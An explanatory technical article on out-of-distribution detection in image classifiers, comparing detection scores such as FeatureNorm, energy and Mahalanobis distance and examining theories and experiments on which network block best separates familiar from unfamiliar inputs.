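# Choosing which layer of a neural network to read for out-of-distribution detection

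## What an out-of-distribution detector reads from a network

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Image classifiers need it because an ordinary classifier trained on ten kinds of object returns one of those ten labels for every picture, including pictures that show none of the ten. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin et al., CVPR 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic system that labels an image of a previously unseen disease as one of the diseases in its training data.

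A detector computes one number per input, the detection score, and rejects the input when the score falls below a threshold. The score can be computed from many points in the network, and the choice can determine whether the detector works. Most detectors use the end of the network, taking either the class probabilities or the values used to compute them. Yu and colleagues found that in some networks the last stage of processing responds about as strongly to unfamiliar images as to familiar ones, while the stage just before it still separates the two.

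In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same kind of data as the training set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods. They call a distribution OOD if the training distribution places almost no probability wherever that distribution places a substantial share of its own. For example, a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. In practice, researchers use a second dataset whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of single objects as near-OOD data, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no such obvious dividing line, so they group its OOD datasets by how badly detectors perform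 on them, which means that the label "near" depends partly on existing detectors.

Papers also differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, because the correct label is still available, while Yu and colleagues count a change of camera settings or style as out-of-distribution.

### One image, block by block

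ResNet18 is a common convolutional network. When trained on CIFAR-10, it takes in each image as three 32 × 32 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grids and computes how strongly each filter matches at each position. The responses of one filter form a channel, and the stack of channels is a feature map. The network then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero.

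Layers are grouped into repeated units called blocks. Yu and colleagues define a block in VGG networks as one convolutional layer with its activation. In ResNet and MobileNet, they use residual blocks, which pass their input through a few layers and add the original input to the result. The supplement to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists the output sizes of ResNet18's eight blocks. The first two produce 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 numbers per image. The middle four produce 128 channels of 16 × 16 and then 256 of 8 × 8, and the last two produce 512 channels of 4 × 4, or 8,192 numbers. Filters in the early blocks mostly respond to edges and other local detail, and those in the late blocks to more abstract content.

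After the eighth block the network averages each channel over its 16 positions. What remains is a feature vector *f* of 512 numbers. The classification layer holds one weight vector $W_i$ for each class and multiplies it with *f* to get that class's logit:

$$v_i = W_i \cdot f = \lVert f \rVert \, \lVert W_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

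$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

Increasing the length of the feature vector can make a prediction look more certain, even if the vector's direction stays the same. For example, with three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the vector doubles in length, the logits become 10, 4 and 2, and the top probability rises to 0.997.

Papers use "penultimate" for different parts of a network. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses "penultimate layer" for the layer whose output enters the classification layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) likewise calls the 512 pooled numbers of a ResNet-18 the penultimate feature. Those numbers come from block eight, the last block, whereas the penultimate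 *block* of Yu and colleagues is block seven. Both blocks produce 512 channels of 4 × 4, so the size of a feature map doesn't show which block it came from. Moving back one block skips one convolution in VGG11, two in ResNet18 and three in ResNet50.

### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

Under the usual convention, a high score means the input is familiar. Developers typically set the threshold so that 95% of ID images score above it, which requires no OOD data. They do need OOD images to measure how well the detector works, and they mostly use two metrics to do so.

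AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID images score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD images score 6 and 2. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 4 against 6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 50%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower values are better. In a test with 200 familiar images and 50 unfamiliar ones, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 190 of the familiar images as familiar. If it also accepts 15 of the unfamiliar images, FPR95 is 30%.

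This definition of FPR95 treats ID inputs as the positives. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, as do Yu and colleagues in later work and the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022). In version 1.5 of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues switched to treating OOD inputs as the positives. The threshold is then set to detect 95% of OOD images, and the false positives are ID images that the detector rejects. The same detector can have very different FPR95 values under the two conventions. AUROC is the same under both, so it is safer to compare across papers.

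### The common scores

Five scores recur in this literature. All are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network and don't change its weights. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts such scores by whether they use the model's outputs or its features.

The oldest of the five is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$, which is 0.936 in the example above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

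ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes that baseline in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant *T* before the softmax, and it first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability *S*:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$$

The shift tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. With *T* = 1000 and ε = 0.0012, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet images. However, Liang and colleagues tuned both constants on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, and a deployed system rarely has such images. Yu and colleagues set the constants without OOD data when they use ODIN for comparison.

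The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{v_i/T}$$

Detectors use $-E$ so that a higher score again means a more familiar input. With *T* = 1, the logits 5, 2 and 1 give 5.07. Adding 4 to each logit raises $-E$ to 9.07 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number with top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing the softmax score with negative energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. On the Textures dataset, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%. The two measures can disagree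 because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on all of them. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula but first subtracts each logit's average on ID data, because some classes get larger logits whatever the image.

The remaining two scores measure distance. Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and take the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

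$$M(x) = \max_c \, -(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to the distance, and the same deviation in the second adds 0.09.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on their network's features and rejected it. They instead scale every feature vector to length one and use the negative distance to the *k*-th nearest training vector as the score, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10. On one ResNet-18, this method had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. On house numbers alone, Mahalanobis distance did much better, at 9.24% against 27.97%. In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues also found that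 no method was best on every dataset.

In their usual form, all of these scores depend on the last block. Maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy are calculated from the logits, which the classification layer computes from the last block's pooled output. The distance scores usually use that pooled output directly. Only the Mahalanobis score was introduced with a version for other depths, in which Lee and colleagues also compute it at earlier layers and add up the results with learned weights.

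### FeatureNorm

FeatureNorm, the score of Yu and colleagues, applies to any block. For each channel *m* of the feature map, it squares the positive activations, adds them up over all positions and takes the square root. It then averages over the *M* channels:

$$a_m = \sqrt{\sum_{w,h} \max(z_m(w,h),\,0)^2} \qquad \text{FeatureNorm} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m$$

For example, a block might have two channels of four positions each. The activations in the first channel are 3, −1, 4 and 0. Negative activations count as zero, so the channel's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The activations in the second channel are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its norm is 1. FeatureNorm is the average of the two norms, 3.

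The idea is that training shapes filters to respond to the training classes, so a familiar image should produce a large value and an unfamiliar one a small value. This holds in some blocks but not in others.

FeatureNorm differs from the length of the feature vector, even at the last block, because it depends on how concentrated the activations are, which average pooling erases. For example, a channel with values 3, −1, 4 and 0 and a channel with 1.5 at every position both pool to 1.5, but FeatureNorm computes a norm of 5 for the first and 3 for the second.

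Raw norms from different blocks are not comparable. The formula sums over positions, so activations of the same size give a norm eight times as large on a 32 × 32 grid as on a 4 × 4 grid. Yu and colleagues therefore compare blocks using a ratio, NormRatio.

### A block and a statistic

Every detector requires choosing which block to read and which statistic to compute there. Together, these two choices make up a readout. When a readout fails, the block may hold no usable information, or the statistic may have discarded usable information the block held.

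A statistic discards much of the information in the activations. FeatureNorm ignores which channels respond, so swapping the two channels in the example leaves its value at 3. The nearest-neighbour score keeps each vector's direction but discards its size, because it scales every vector to length one. If FeatureNorm has an AUROC near 50% at some block, the size of the activations does not separate familiar from unfamiliar images there, but their pattern still might.

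The choice of statistic can greatly affect detection, as an ablation in the supplement to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* shows. On WRN28, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm as defined above had an FPR95 of 3.83% against house numbers. Replacing the root of summed squares with the sum of absolute activations raised this to 26.11%, while using only the largest activation in each channel lowered it to 2.93%. Using the largest activation also gave the lowest average FPR95 on ResNet18, 23.32% compared with 27.69% for the standard norm, but the standard norm was slightly better on average on WRN28. A statistic other than FeatureNorm could also rank the blocks differently.

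### Two meanings of overconfidence

Researchers use "overconfidence" for two faults. One is a high predicted probability, or a strong response inside the network, on an input that the network has no basis for classifying. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average maximum softmax probability of 91%. The maximum softmax probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher. This kind of overconfidence harms detection only to the extent that it narrows the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

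The other fault is that a classifier's probabilities can be too high even on familiar inputs. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions made with probability 0.8, about 80 should be right. If only 70 are right, the classifier is overconfident by ten percentage points. They found that a 110-layer ResNet was substantially overconfident on CIFAR-100, while a much older five-layer design was close to calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other work has since corroborated some of these findings.

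A network can be well calibrated on familiar images and still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. For example, it could be right on 80% of the CIFAR-10 photographs to which it gives probability 0.8, yet give 0.99 to one of the CIFAR-10 classes when shown a house number. The calibration methods that Guo and colleagues test assume that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so good calibration in their tests doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar images. Yu and colleagues nonetheless cite this work when they attribute the last block's poor separation to overconfidence. They measured large norms on unfamiliar images, which is a different fault from miscalibration on familiar ones and needs a separate explanation.

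## Theory: why the last block can respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs

Yu and colleagues argue that the training loss causes the last block's large responses. They start from the logit formula, $v_i = \lVert f\rVert\,\lVert W_i\rVert\cos\theta_i$, in which a longer feature vector $f$ makes a prediction look more certain without changing the predicted class.

### Why cross-entropy training favours large norms

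Consider two classes whose weight vectors have length one, and a training image whose feature vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the correct class and 0.3 with the other. The logits differ by 0.4 times the norm of *f*, and the softmax probability of the correct class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,\lVert f \rVert}}$$

This is 0.69 at a norm of 2 and 0.98 at a norm of 10, although the vector points in the same direction in both cases.

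Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log *p* for the correct class. In the example, it falls from 0.37 to 0.02 as the norm grows from 2 to 10. No finite norm gives *p* = 1, where the loss would be zero, so a longer vector always lowers the loss for a correctly classified image. Longer class weights have the same effect. For a misclassified image, a longer vector raises the loss. If the two cosines in the example are swapped, the loss rises from 1.17 to 4.02. Training therefore favours large norms once the network classifies most training images correctly. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the growth.

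The loss is computed only on training images, so it doesn't determine how strongly the network responds to an unfamiliar image, such as a house number. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which unrecognisable or adversarially altered images fooled networks, which implies that unseen images can activate the filters. They also cite reports that unknown images often have feature vectors with smaller norms than known ones. The loss therefore explains why norms in the last block are large, but not why unfamiliar images should get norms as large as familiar ones.

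It is also unclear why the last block should differ from earlier ones. Yu and colleagues point out that its pooled output enters the logit directly. But in a plain ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the logits, so training can lower the loss by enlarging the weights in any layer. Skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, complicate the relationship between weights and logits.

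Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise another objection. They trained a network with weight decay and found that its feature norms fell overall during training, but ID images still had clearly larger norms than OOD images. Growing norms therefore can't explain the separation.

### Scaling an input until the network is certain

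*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that high confidence on some unfamiliar inputs follows from the architecture. As long as the same ReLU units stay active (above zero), the network is an affine function of its input, meaning one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are linear, so they don't change this. The affine function changes when a different set of units becomes active, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, each with its own affine function. Max pooling is piecewise linear, so networks that use it also split the input space this way.

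Now multiply an input *x* by a growing factor α. The scaled inputs lie on a straight ray from the origin. Every region is convex, so the ray can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. From that point on, each logit is a straight line in α:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the row for class *k* in that region's matrix, and $a_k$ is a constant. The logit with the largest slope eventually becomes the largest, and its margin over the others grows without limit. For example, suppose two logits are 0.5α − 3 and 0.3α + 1. The second class has a probability of 0.88 at α = 10, the two classes are tied at α = 20, and the first class has a probability of 0.998 at α = 50.

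The theorem is that for almost every *x*, the top softmax probability tends to 1 as α grows. It requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes' logits would not grow with α. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, doesn't avoid the result, because the gap between the top logit and the others still grows without limit.

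Other architectures can behave differently. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to each training point, give nearly uniform probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class can also prevent overconfidence, because the added class comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that when fully connected ReLU networks have many more parameters than they need, training them with gradient descent leads to predictions that converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin.

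Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. For each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest scaling factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 8.1 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 1.5 for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Most of the scaled inputs exceeded the valid pixel range. When Hein and colleagues moved them back into that range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

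Those corrected images no longer lie on the ray, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They are also very unlike photographs. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image would be at the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with coloured specks. Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The same network's average top probability was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images.

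Within the pixel range, the outcome also depends on training. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise and on the worst variations of that noise they could find. The share of corrected images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The median scaling factor rose to 45.3 but remained finite, as the theorem requires.

The theorem concerns the network's final output, but similar reasoning applies to any block. The layers up to that block also form a ReLU network, so each activation in the block becomes a straight line in α. If any of these lines rises, the block's FeatureNorm grows without limit. FeatureNorm would then classify a strongly scaled input as familiar at every depth, so reading an earlier block would not help.

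### The classifier hidden in each layer

Park and colleagues argue that familiar images tend to have larger feature norms because the norm of a layer's activations approximates the top logit of a classifier hidden in that layer. They prove this approximation for a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of fully connected layers, and leave out bias terms for simplicity.

They begin by rewriting the network's logits in terms of an arbitrary hidden layer *l*. Let $a^{(l)}$ be that layer's activations. For any one input, each ReLU above the layer multiplies its incoming value by 1 or by 0. All the layers above *l* therefore act on this input as a single matrix *C*, which is the product of their weights and those ones and zeros:

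$$\psi(x) = C^{(l)}(x)\,a^{(l)}$$

Here ψ is the vector of logits. The equation is exact, but *C* depends on the input because different inputs activate different units. Row *k* of *C* contains the weight of each layer *l* activation in the logit of class *k*.

Next, Park and colleagues binarise this matrix by replacing each positive entry with 1 and every other entry with −1. The result defines the hidden classifier:

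$$\bar\psi^{(l)}(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(C^{(l)}(x)\big)\,a^{(l)}$$

For each class, the hidden classifier adds the activations that count in favour of the class and subtracts those that count against it, giving them all equal weight.

The proof then assumes that training has aligned the signs for the correct class with the layer's activation pattern, which is 1 for each active unit and −1 for each inactive one. The classifier then subtracts only units whose activation is zero. The hidden logit of the correct class equals the sum of all activations, which is their l1 norm. When the alignment is imperfect, the theorem bounds the difference:

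$$0 \le \lVert a\rVert_1 - \bar\psi_k(x) \le \lVert a\rVert_\infty\,\lVert \mathrm{sign}(a) - b_k\rVert_1$$

In this formula, $b_k$ is the row of signs for class *k*, and $\lVert a\rVert_\infty$ is the largest activation. Suppose a layer has activations 3, 0, 1 and 2, so its l1 norm is 6 and its activation pattern is (1, −1, 1, 1). If the signs for the correct class match this pattern, the hidden logit is also 6. If the last sign is −1 instead, the hidden logit is 3 − 0 + 1 − 2 = 2. The norm and the hidden logit then differ by 4, which is within the theorem's bound of 3 × 2 = 6.

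A corollary extends the result to OOD inputs. Let δ be the theorem's upper bound for an OOD input and its top hidden class. If that input's top hidden logit plus δ is smaller than the top hidden logit of every ID input, then

$$\lVert a(x_{\text{ood}})\rVert_1 \le \max_k \bar\psi_k(x_{\text{ood}}) + \delta < \max_k \bar\psi_k(x_{\text{id}}) \le \lVert a(x_{\text{id}})\rVert_1$$

so the OOD input has a smaller norm than every ID input.

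The corollary assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory that guarantees, under regularity conditions, that hidden classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs. They do not prove this themselves. If every OOD input met the corollary's condition, the norm would have an AUROC of 100%, which real detectors rarely approach.

The left half of the theorem also implies that norms can fail. A norm can't be smaller than any of its hidden logits, so an unfamiliar image that makes the hidden classifier confident must also have a large norm. A last block that responds strongly to house numbers is therefore consistent with the theorem. Park and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their norm-based score did worse than distance scores on Textures, which they attribute to overconfidence on far-OOD images.

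The first step of the proof carries over to convolutional networks, because convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are linear. Whether the signs align has to be tested empirically. Park and colleagues trained a perceptron with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked the hidden classifier in each layer for 200 epochs. The hidden classifiers became more accurate and more certain, while the mismatch in signs and the difference between the norm and the hidden logit both shrank. This supports the alignment assumption for a small perceptron. A ResNet has more varied layers, and its signs may align less well at some depths.

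FeatureNorm also uses a different norm from the theorem. It takes the square root of the summed squares within each channel, while the theorem uses a plain sum. For 512 non-negative numbers, the plain sum can be anywhere from 1 to about 22.6 times the root of the summed squares, so the norms can rank two images differently.

The rewriting works for any layer, so the theorem explains how the norm can carry a signal throughout the network, but it doesn't rank the layers. Both the alignment and the hidden classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs can vary with depth in ways that only measurement can show. Park and colleagues chose the last hidden layer for their score because deeper layers did better in their tests.

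### Neural collapse and the loss of detail

A different explanation starts from what late layers remove. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they have stopped making errors on the training set. In this phase the last-layer features of the training images take on a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

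- The feature vectors of each class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The class weights line up with the class means.
- The classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) writes the first part in terms of the covariance of features within classes:

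$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\Big[(h_c^i-\mu_c)(h_c^i-\mu_c)^\top\Big] \to 0$$

Here $h_c^i$ is the feature vector of the *i*-th training image of class *c*, and $\mu_c$ is the class mean. This arrangement of the means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/9, and the ten means together span only nine of the 512 dimensions of ResNet18's feature space.

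Real networks only approach this state. The process is gradual and starts before training error reaches zero, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024). *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but did not show the same collapse on test images. A deployed detector receives new images, so even familiar inputs will be more spread out than the theory suggests.

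Collapse gives a reason to expect the last block to miss unfamiliar inputs. A feature that varies among images of the same class doesn't help the classifier, and collapse removes it, even though it might have marked an image as unfamiliar. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles doesn't need a filter that responds to printed digits. If late layers discard that filter's response, the last block receives only the edges and colours that a house number shares with cars or ships.

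Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that this compression can start well before the last layer. They attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of a trained network and found the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but reduced the representations to roughly as many directions as there were classes. In a 34-layer ResNet, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100. The tunnel was shorter with more training classes and longer in deeper perceptrons.

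Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes to classify ten CIFAR-100 classes from the features of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments the best layer was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell as the features spanned fewer directions. They call this out-of-distribution performance, but the task was transfer, in which the probe gets labelled examples of the new classes, which a detector doesn't have. The experiment shows that late layers lose information about unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show whether they also make those images harder to detect.

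In at least one case, the layer with more collapsed features was worse for transfer learning but better for out-of-distribution detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares an encoder with a projector, a few extra layers placed after it, in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The projector's features were far more collapsed. For one version of the network, the average transfer error over eight other datasets was 84.37% with the projector and 57.42% with the encoder, as the compression argument predicts. The average detection error was 69.49% with the projector and 90.59% with the encoder.

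### When compression shrinks unfamiliar inputs

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a reason why compression might help detection. They observed that the features of training images and the weights of the next layer mostly occupy the same few directions. An unfamiliar image's features lie less in those directions, so the next layer passes on a weaker signal. The signal keeps weakening over the layers until the constant bias terms dominate the output. The prediction then approaches the best guess the network could make without seeing the image, which for ten equally common classes is a probability of 10% for each class.

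Kang and colleagues tested this with a four-layer network on rotated handwritten digits and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. In the later layers, the squared size of the signal fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased, with larger drops in deeper layers. The share of the features that lay in the weights' main directions also fell. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved closer to the constant guess as the data became less like the training data, except when the inputs were adversarial.

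Compression can make an unfamiliar input easier or harder to detect. Suppose a layer has three features and the next layer uses only the first two. A familiar image with features (3, 4, 0) has a norm of 5 both before and after compression. An unfamiliar image with features (0, 3, 4) also starts with a norm of 5, but compression reduces it to 3, which distinguishes it from the familiar image. Another unfamiliar image has features (3, 4, 12). After compression it is identical to the familiar image, so no later statistic can separate the two. Before compression its norm was 13, so a detector that treats large norms as familiar would have accepted it even more readily, but a distance score could have detected it from its unusual third feature.

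Smaller norms don't help every detector, either. When *Mahalanobis++* (2025) halved the length of OOD feature vectors, the ordinary Mahalanobis score classified all of them as in-distribution.

Collapse might also make unfamiliar images stand out by direction. *NECO* (2023) reports that as training continues, the average feature vector of OOD data becomes nearly orthogonal to each ID class mean. Its detection score, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes it, is the share of a feature vector's length that lies within the main directions of the ID data:

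$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P^\top h\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

The columns of *P* are those main directions. Two vectors of length 10 could have projections of length 9 and 3 onto the ID directions, so they would score 0.9 and 0.3 despite having the same norm. In such a case, the last block holds the evidence, but FeatureNorm discards it. However, *NECO* reports orthogonality for the average OOD vector, and the vectors of individual OOD images can still point towards a class.

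Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps detection overall. *NECO* cites experiments by Haas and colleagues as evidence that it can help, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the observation that collapse-like features make OOD data harder to separate. *BootOOD* (2025) is designed to benefit from collapse. Because collapse gives ID features similar norms in every class, *BootOOD* trains an additional part of the network to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by norm.

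### Where the predictions about depth conflict

| Explanation | Expected norm of unfamiliar inputs | Expected effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from cross-entropy | Large if they activate the trained filters | Last block most at risk, though the argument is weak |
| Scaling theorem | Grows with the scaling factor | No safe block |
| Hidden classifier | At least as large as the hidden classifier's confidence | No ranking of layers |
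| Loss of detail | No firm prediction | Detection best before compression begins |
| Shrinking signal | Small | Detection by norm improves towards the end |
| Orthogonality under collapse | No firm prediction | Last block works if the detector reads direction |

The clearest conflict is between the shrinking signal and what Yu and colleagues observed. Kang and colleagues would expect unfamiliar images to have their smallest norms, relative to familiar ones, in the last block of a CIFAR-10 network. Yu and colleagues found large norms there and better separation one block earlier. The choice of test images may explain part of the difference. Rotated digits and noisy photographs of cars still belong to the training classes, and the *OpenOOD* benchmark counts such images as in-distribution. Yu and colleagues used different datasets, such as house numbers, which may contain edges and shapes that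 the late filters respond to.

The loss of detail fits the advantage of the penultimate block better, but it doesn't explain why that block would be better than earlier ones. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues placed the start of the tunnel at layer 13. If the first convolution counts as layer 1 and each block adds two layers, layer 13 is the end of the sixth of eight blocks. Block seven would then be inside the tunnel, and some statistic should work at least as well on block six as on block seven. That statistic need not be FeatureNorm, since the lost evidence may lie in the pattern of the activations rather than their size. Networks with many classes have shorter tunnels, which suggests that moving back from the last block should help less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

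## Experiments that test every block in turn

The most direct way to settle a disagreement about depth is to measure every block. The experimenter takes one trained network and one statistic, computes the statistic at each block for ID test images and real OOD images, and calculates each block's AUROC. The network and images stay the same, so a difference in AUROC between two blocks comes from the blocks themselves and from how well the statistic suits each one.

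Such a sweep measures how much a detector could gain if the best block were known in advance. It can't be used to choose a block for a deployed detector, because finding the best block requires the OOD images. The average of the best results on each dataset can also be higher than any single block's average. Suppose blocks six, seven and eight have AUROCs of 80%, 95% and 85% on house numbers, and 90%, 85% and 70% on scenes. Picking the best block for each dataset gives an average of 92.5%, but block seven, the best single block, averages 90%.

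### How the norm changes with depth

Yu and colleagues plotted FeatureNorm at every block for CIFAR-10 images and for several OOD datasets. Images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset had low norms in every block except the last. Scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, had larger norms than CIFAR-10 images in the shallow blocks, and their norms dropped in the deeper ones.

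Yu and colleagues attribute these curves to visual complexity. Shallow filters respond to edges, so a busy picture activates them strongly even if it shows nothing the network has learned to recognise. Deeper filters respond to more specific patterns, which a busy but unfamiliar picture lacks. House numbers are simple images and activate few filters at any depth. This explanation doesn't predict the large norms that house numbers produce in the last block.

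The profiles suggest why the penultimate block can beat the blocks on both sides of it, which the theories did not explain. FeatureNorm treats images with large norms as familiar, so it wrongly accepts busy scenes in a shallow block and house numbers in the last block. In the penultimate block of ResNet18, both kinds of image tend to have smaller norms than CIFAR-10 images. The signal from the scenes weakens with depth, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but house numbers depart from that pattern in the last block.

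If busy scenes lose their large norms only after several deep blocks, detection should improve in networks with more such blocks. FeatureNorm's results fit this prediction, with an FPR95 on the shrunken LSUN scenes of 71.17% with VGG11, 27.08% with ResNet18 and 8.13% with WRN28. However, WRN28 is also much wider and orders the layers inside its blocks differently, so depth may not be the only cause.

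The evidence for the complexity explanation comes from comparing whole datasets. Places365, another collection of scenes, is about as complex as CIFAR-10, and FeatureNorm detects it poorly, as the explanation predicts. But these datasets also differ in content, colour and preparation, and Yu and colleagues did not vary complexity while holding everything else fixed.

### A network in which detection kept improving

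Park and colleagues also measured detection by norm at several depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and their result looks like the opposite. AUROC rose with depth across layers 5, 9, 13 and 17, whether the network was trained with class labels or with self-supervision, which uses none.

Park and colleagues' choice of layers could by itself explain the conflict. They measured layers 5, 9, 13 and 17. The blocks come after the first convolution and have two layers each, so these are the last layers of blocks two, four, six and eight. They didn't measure layer 15, where the penultimate block ends. If the AUROCs of blocks six, seven and eight were 80%, 95% and 90%, skipping block seven would hide the peak and make AUROC appear to rise steadily to the last block.

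The two groups' networks probably differed as well. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 19.8% on house numbers in Park and colleagues' benchmark but 52.12% in Yu and colleagues' experiments, with the same architecture and training data. An earlier block has less to add when the end of the network already separates house numbers as well as it did in Park and colleagues' benchmark.

Park and colleagues also use a different norm, which starts from the plain sum of activations. For their final detector they divide that sum by the number of active units:

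$$\lVert a \rVert_{\mathrm{NAN}} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{\lVert a\rVert_0}$$

The negative-aware norm divides the sum of a layer's activations by the number of active units. Activations of 6, 0, 0 and 2 add up to 8 over two active units, so they score 4, while activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 add up to 8 over four and score 2. The division helps because familiar images tend to activate fewer units in the last hidden layer.

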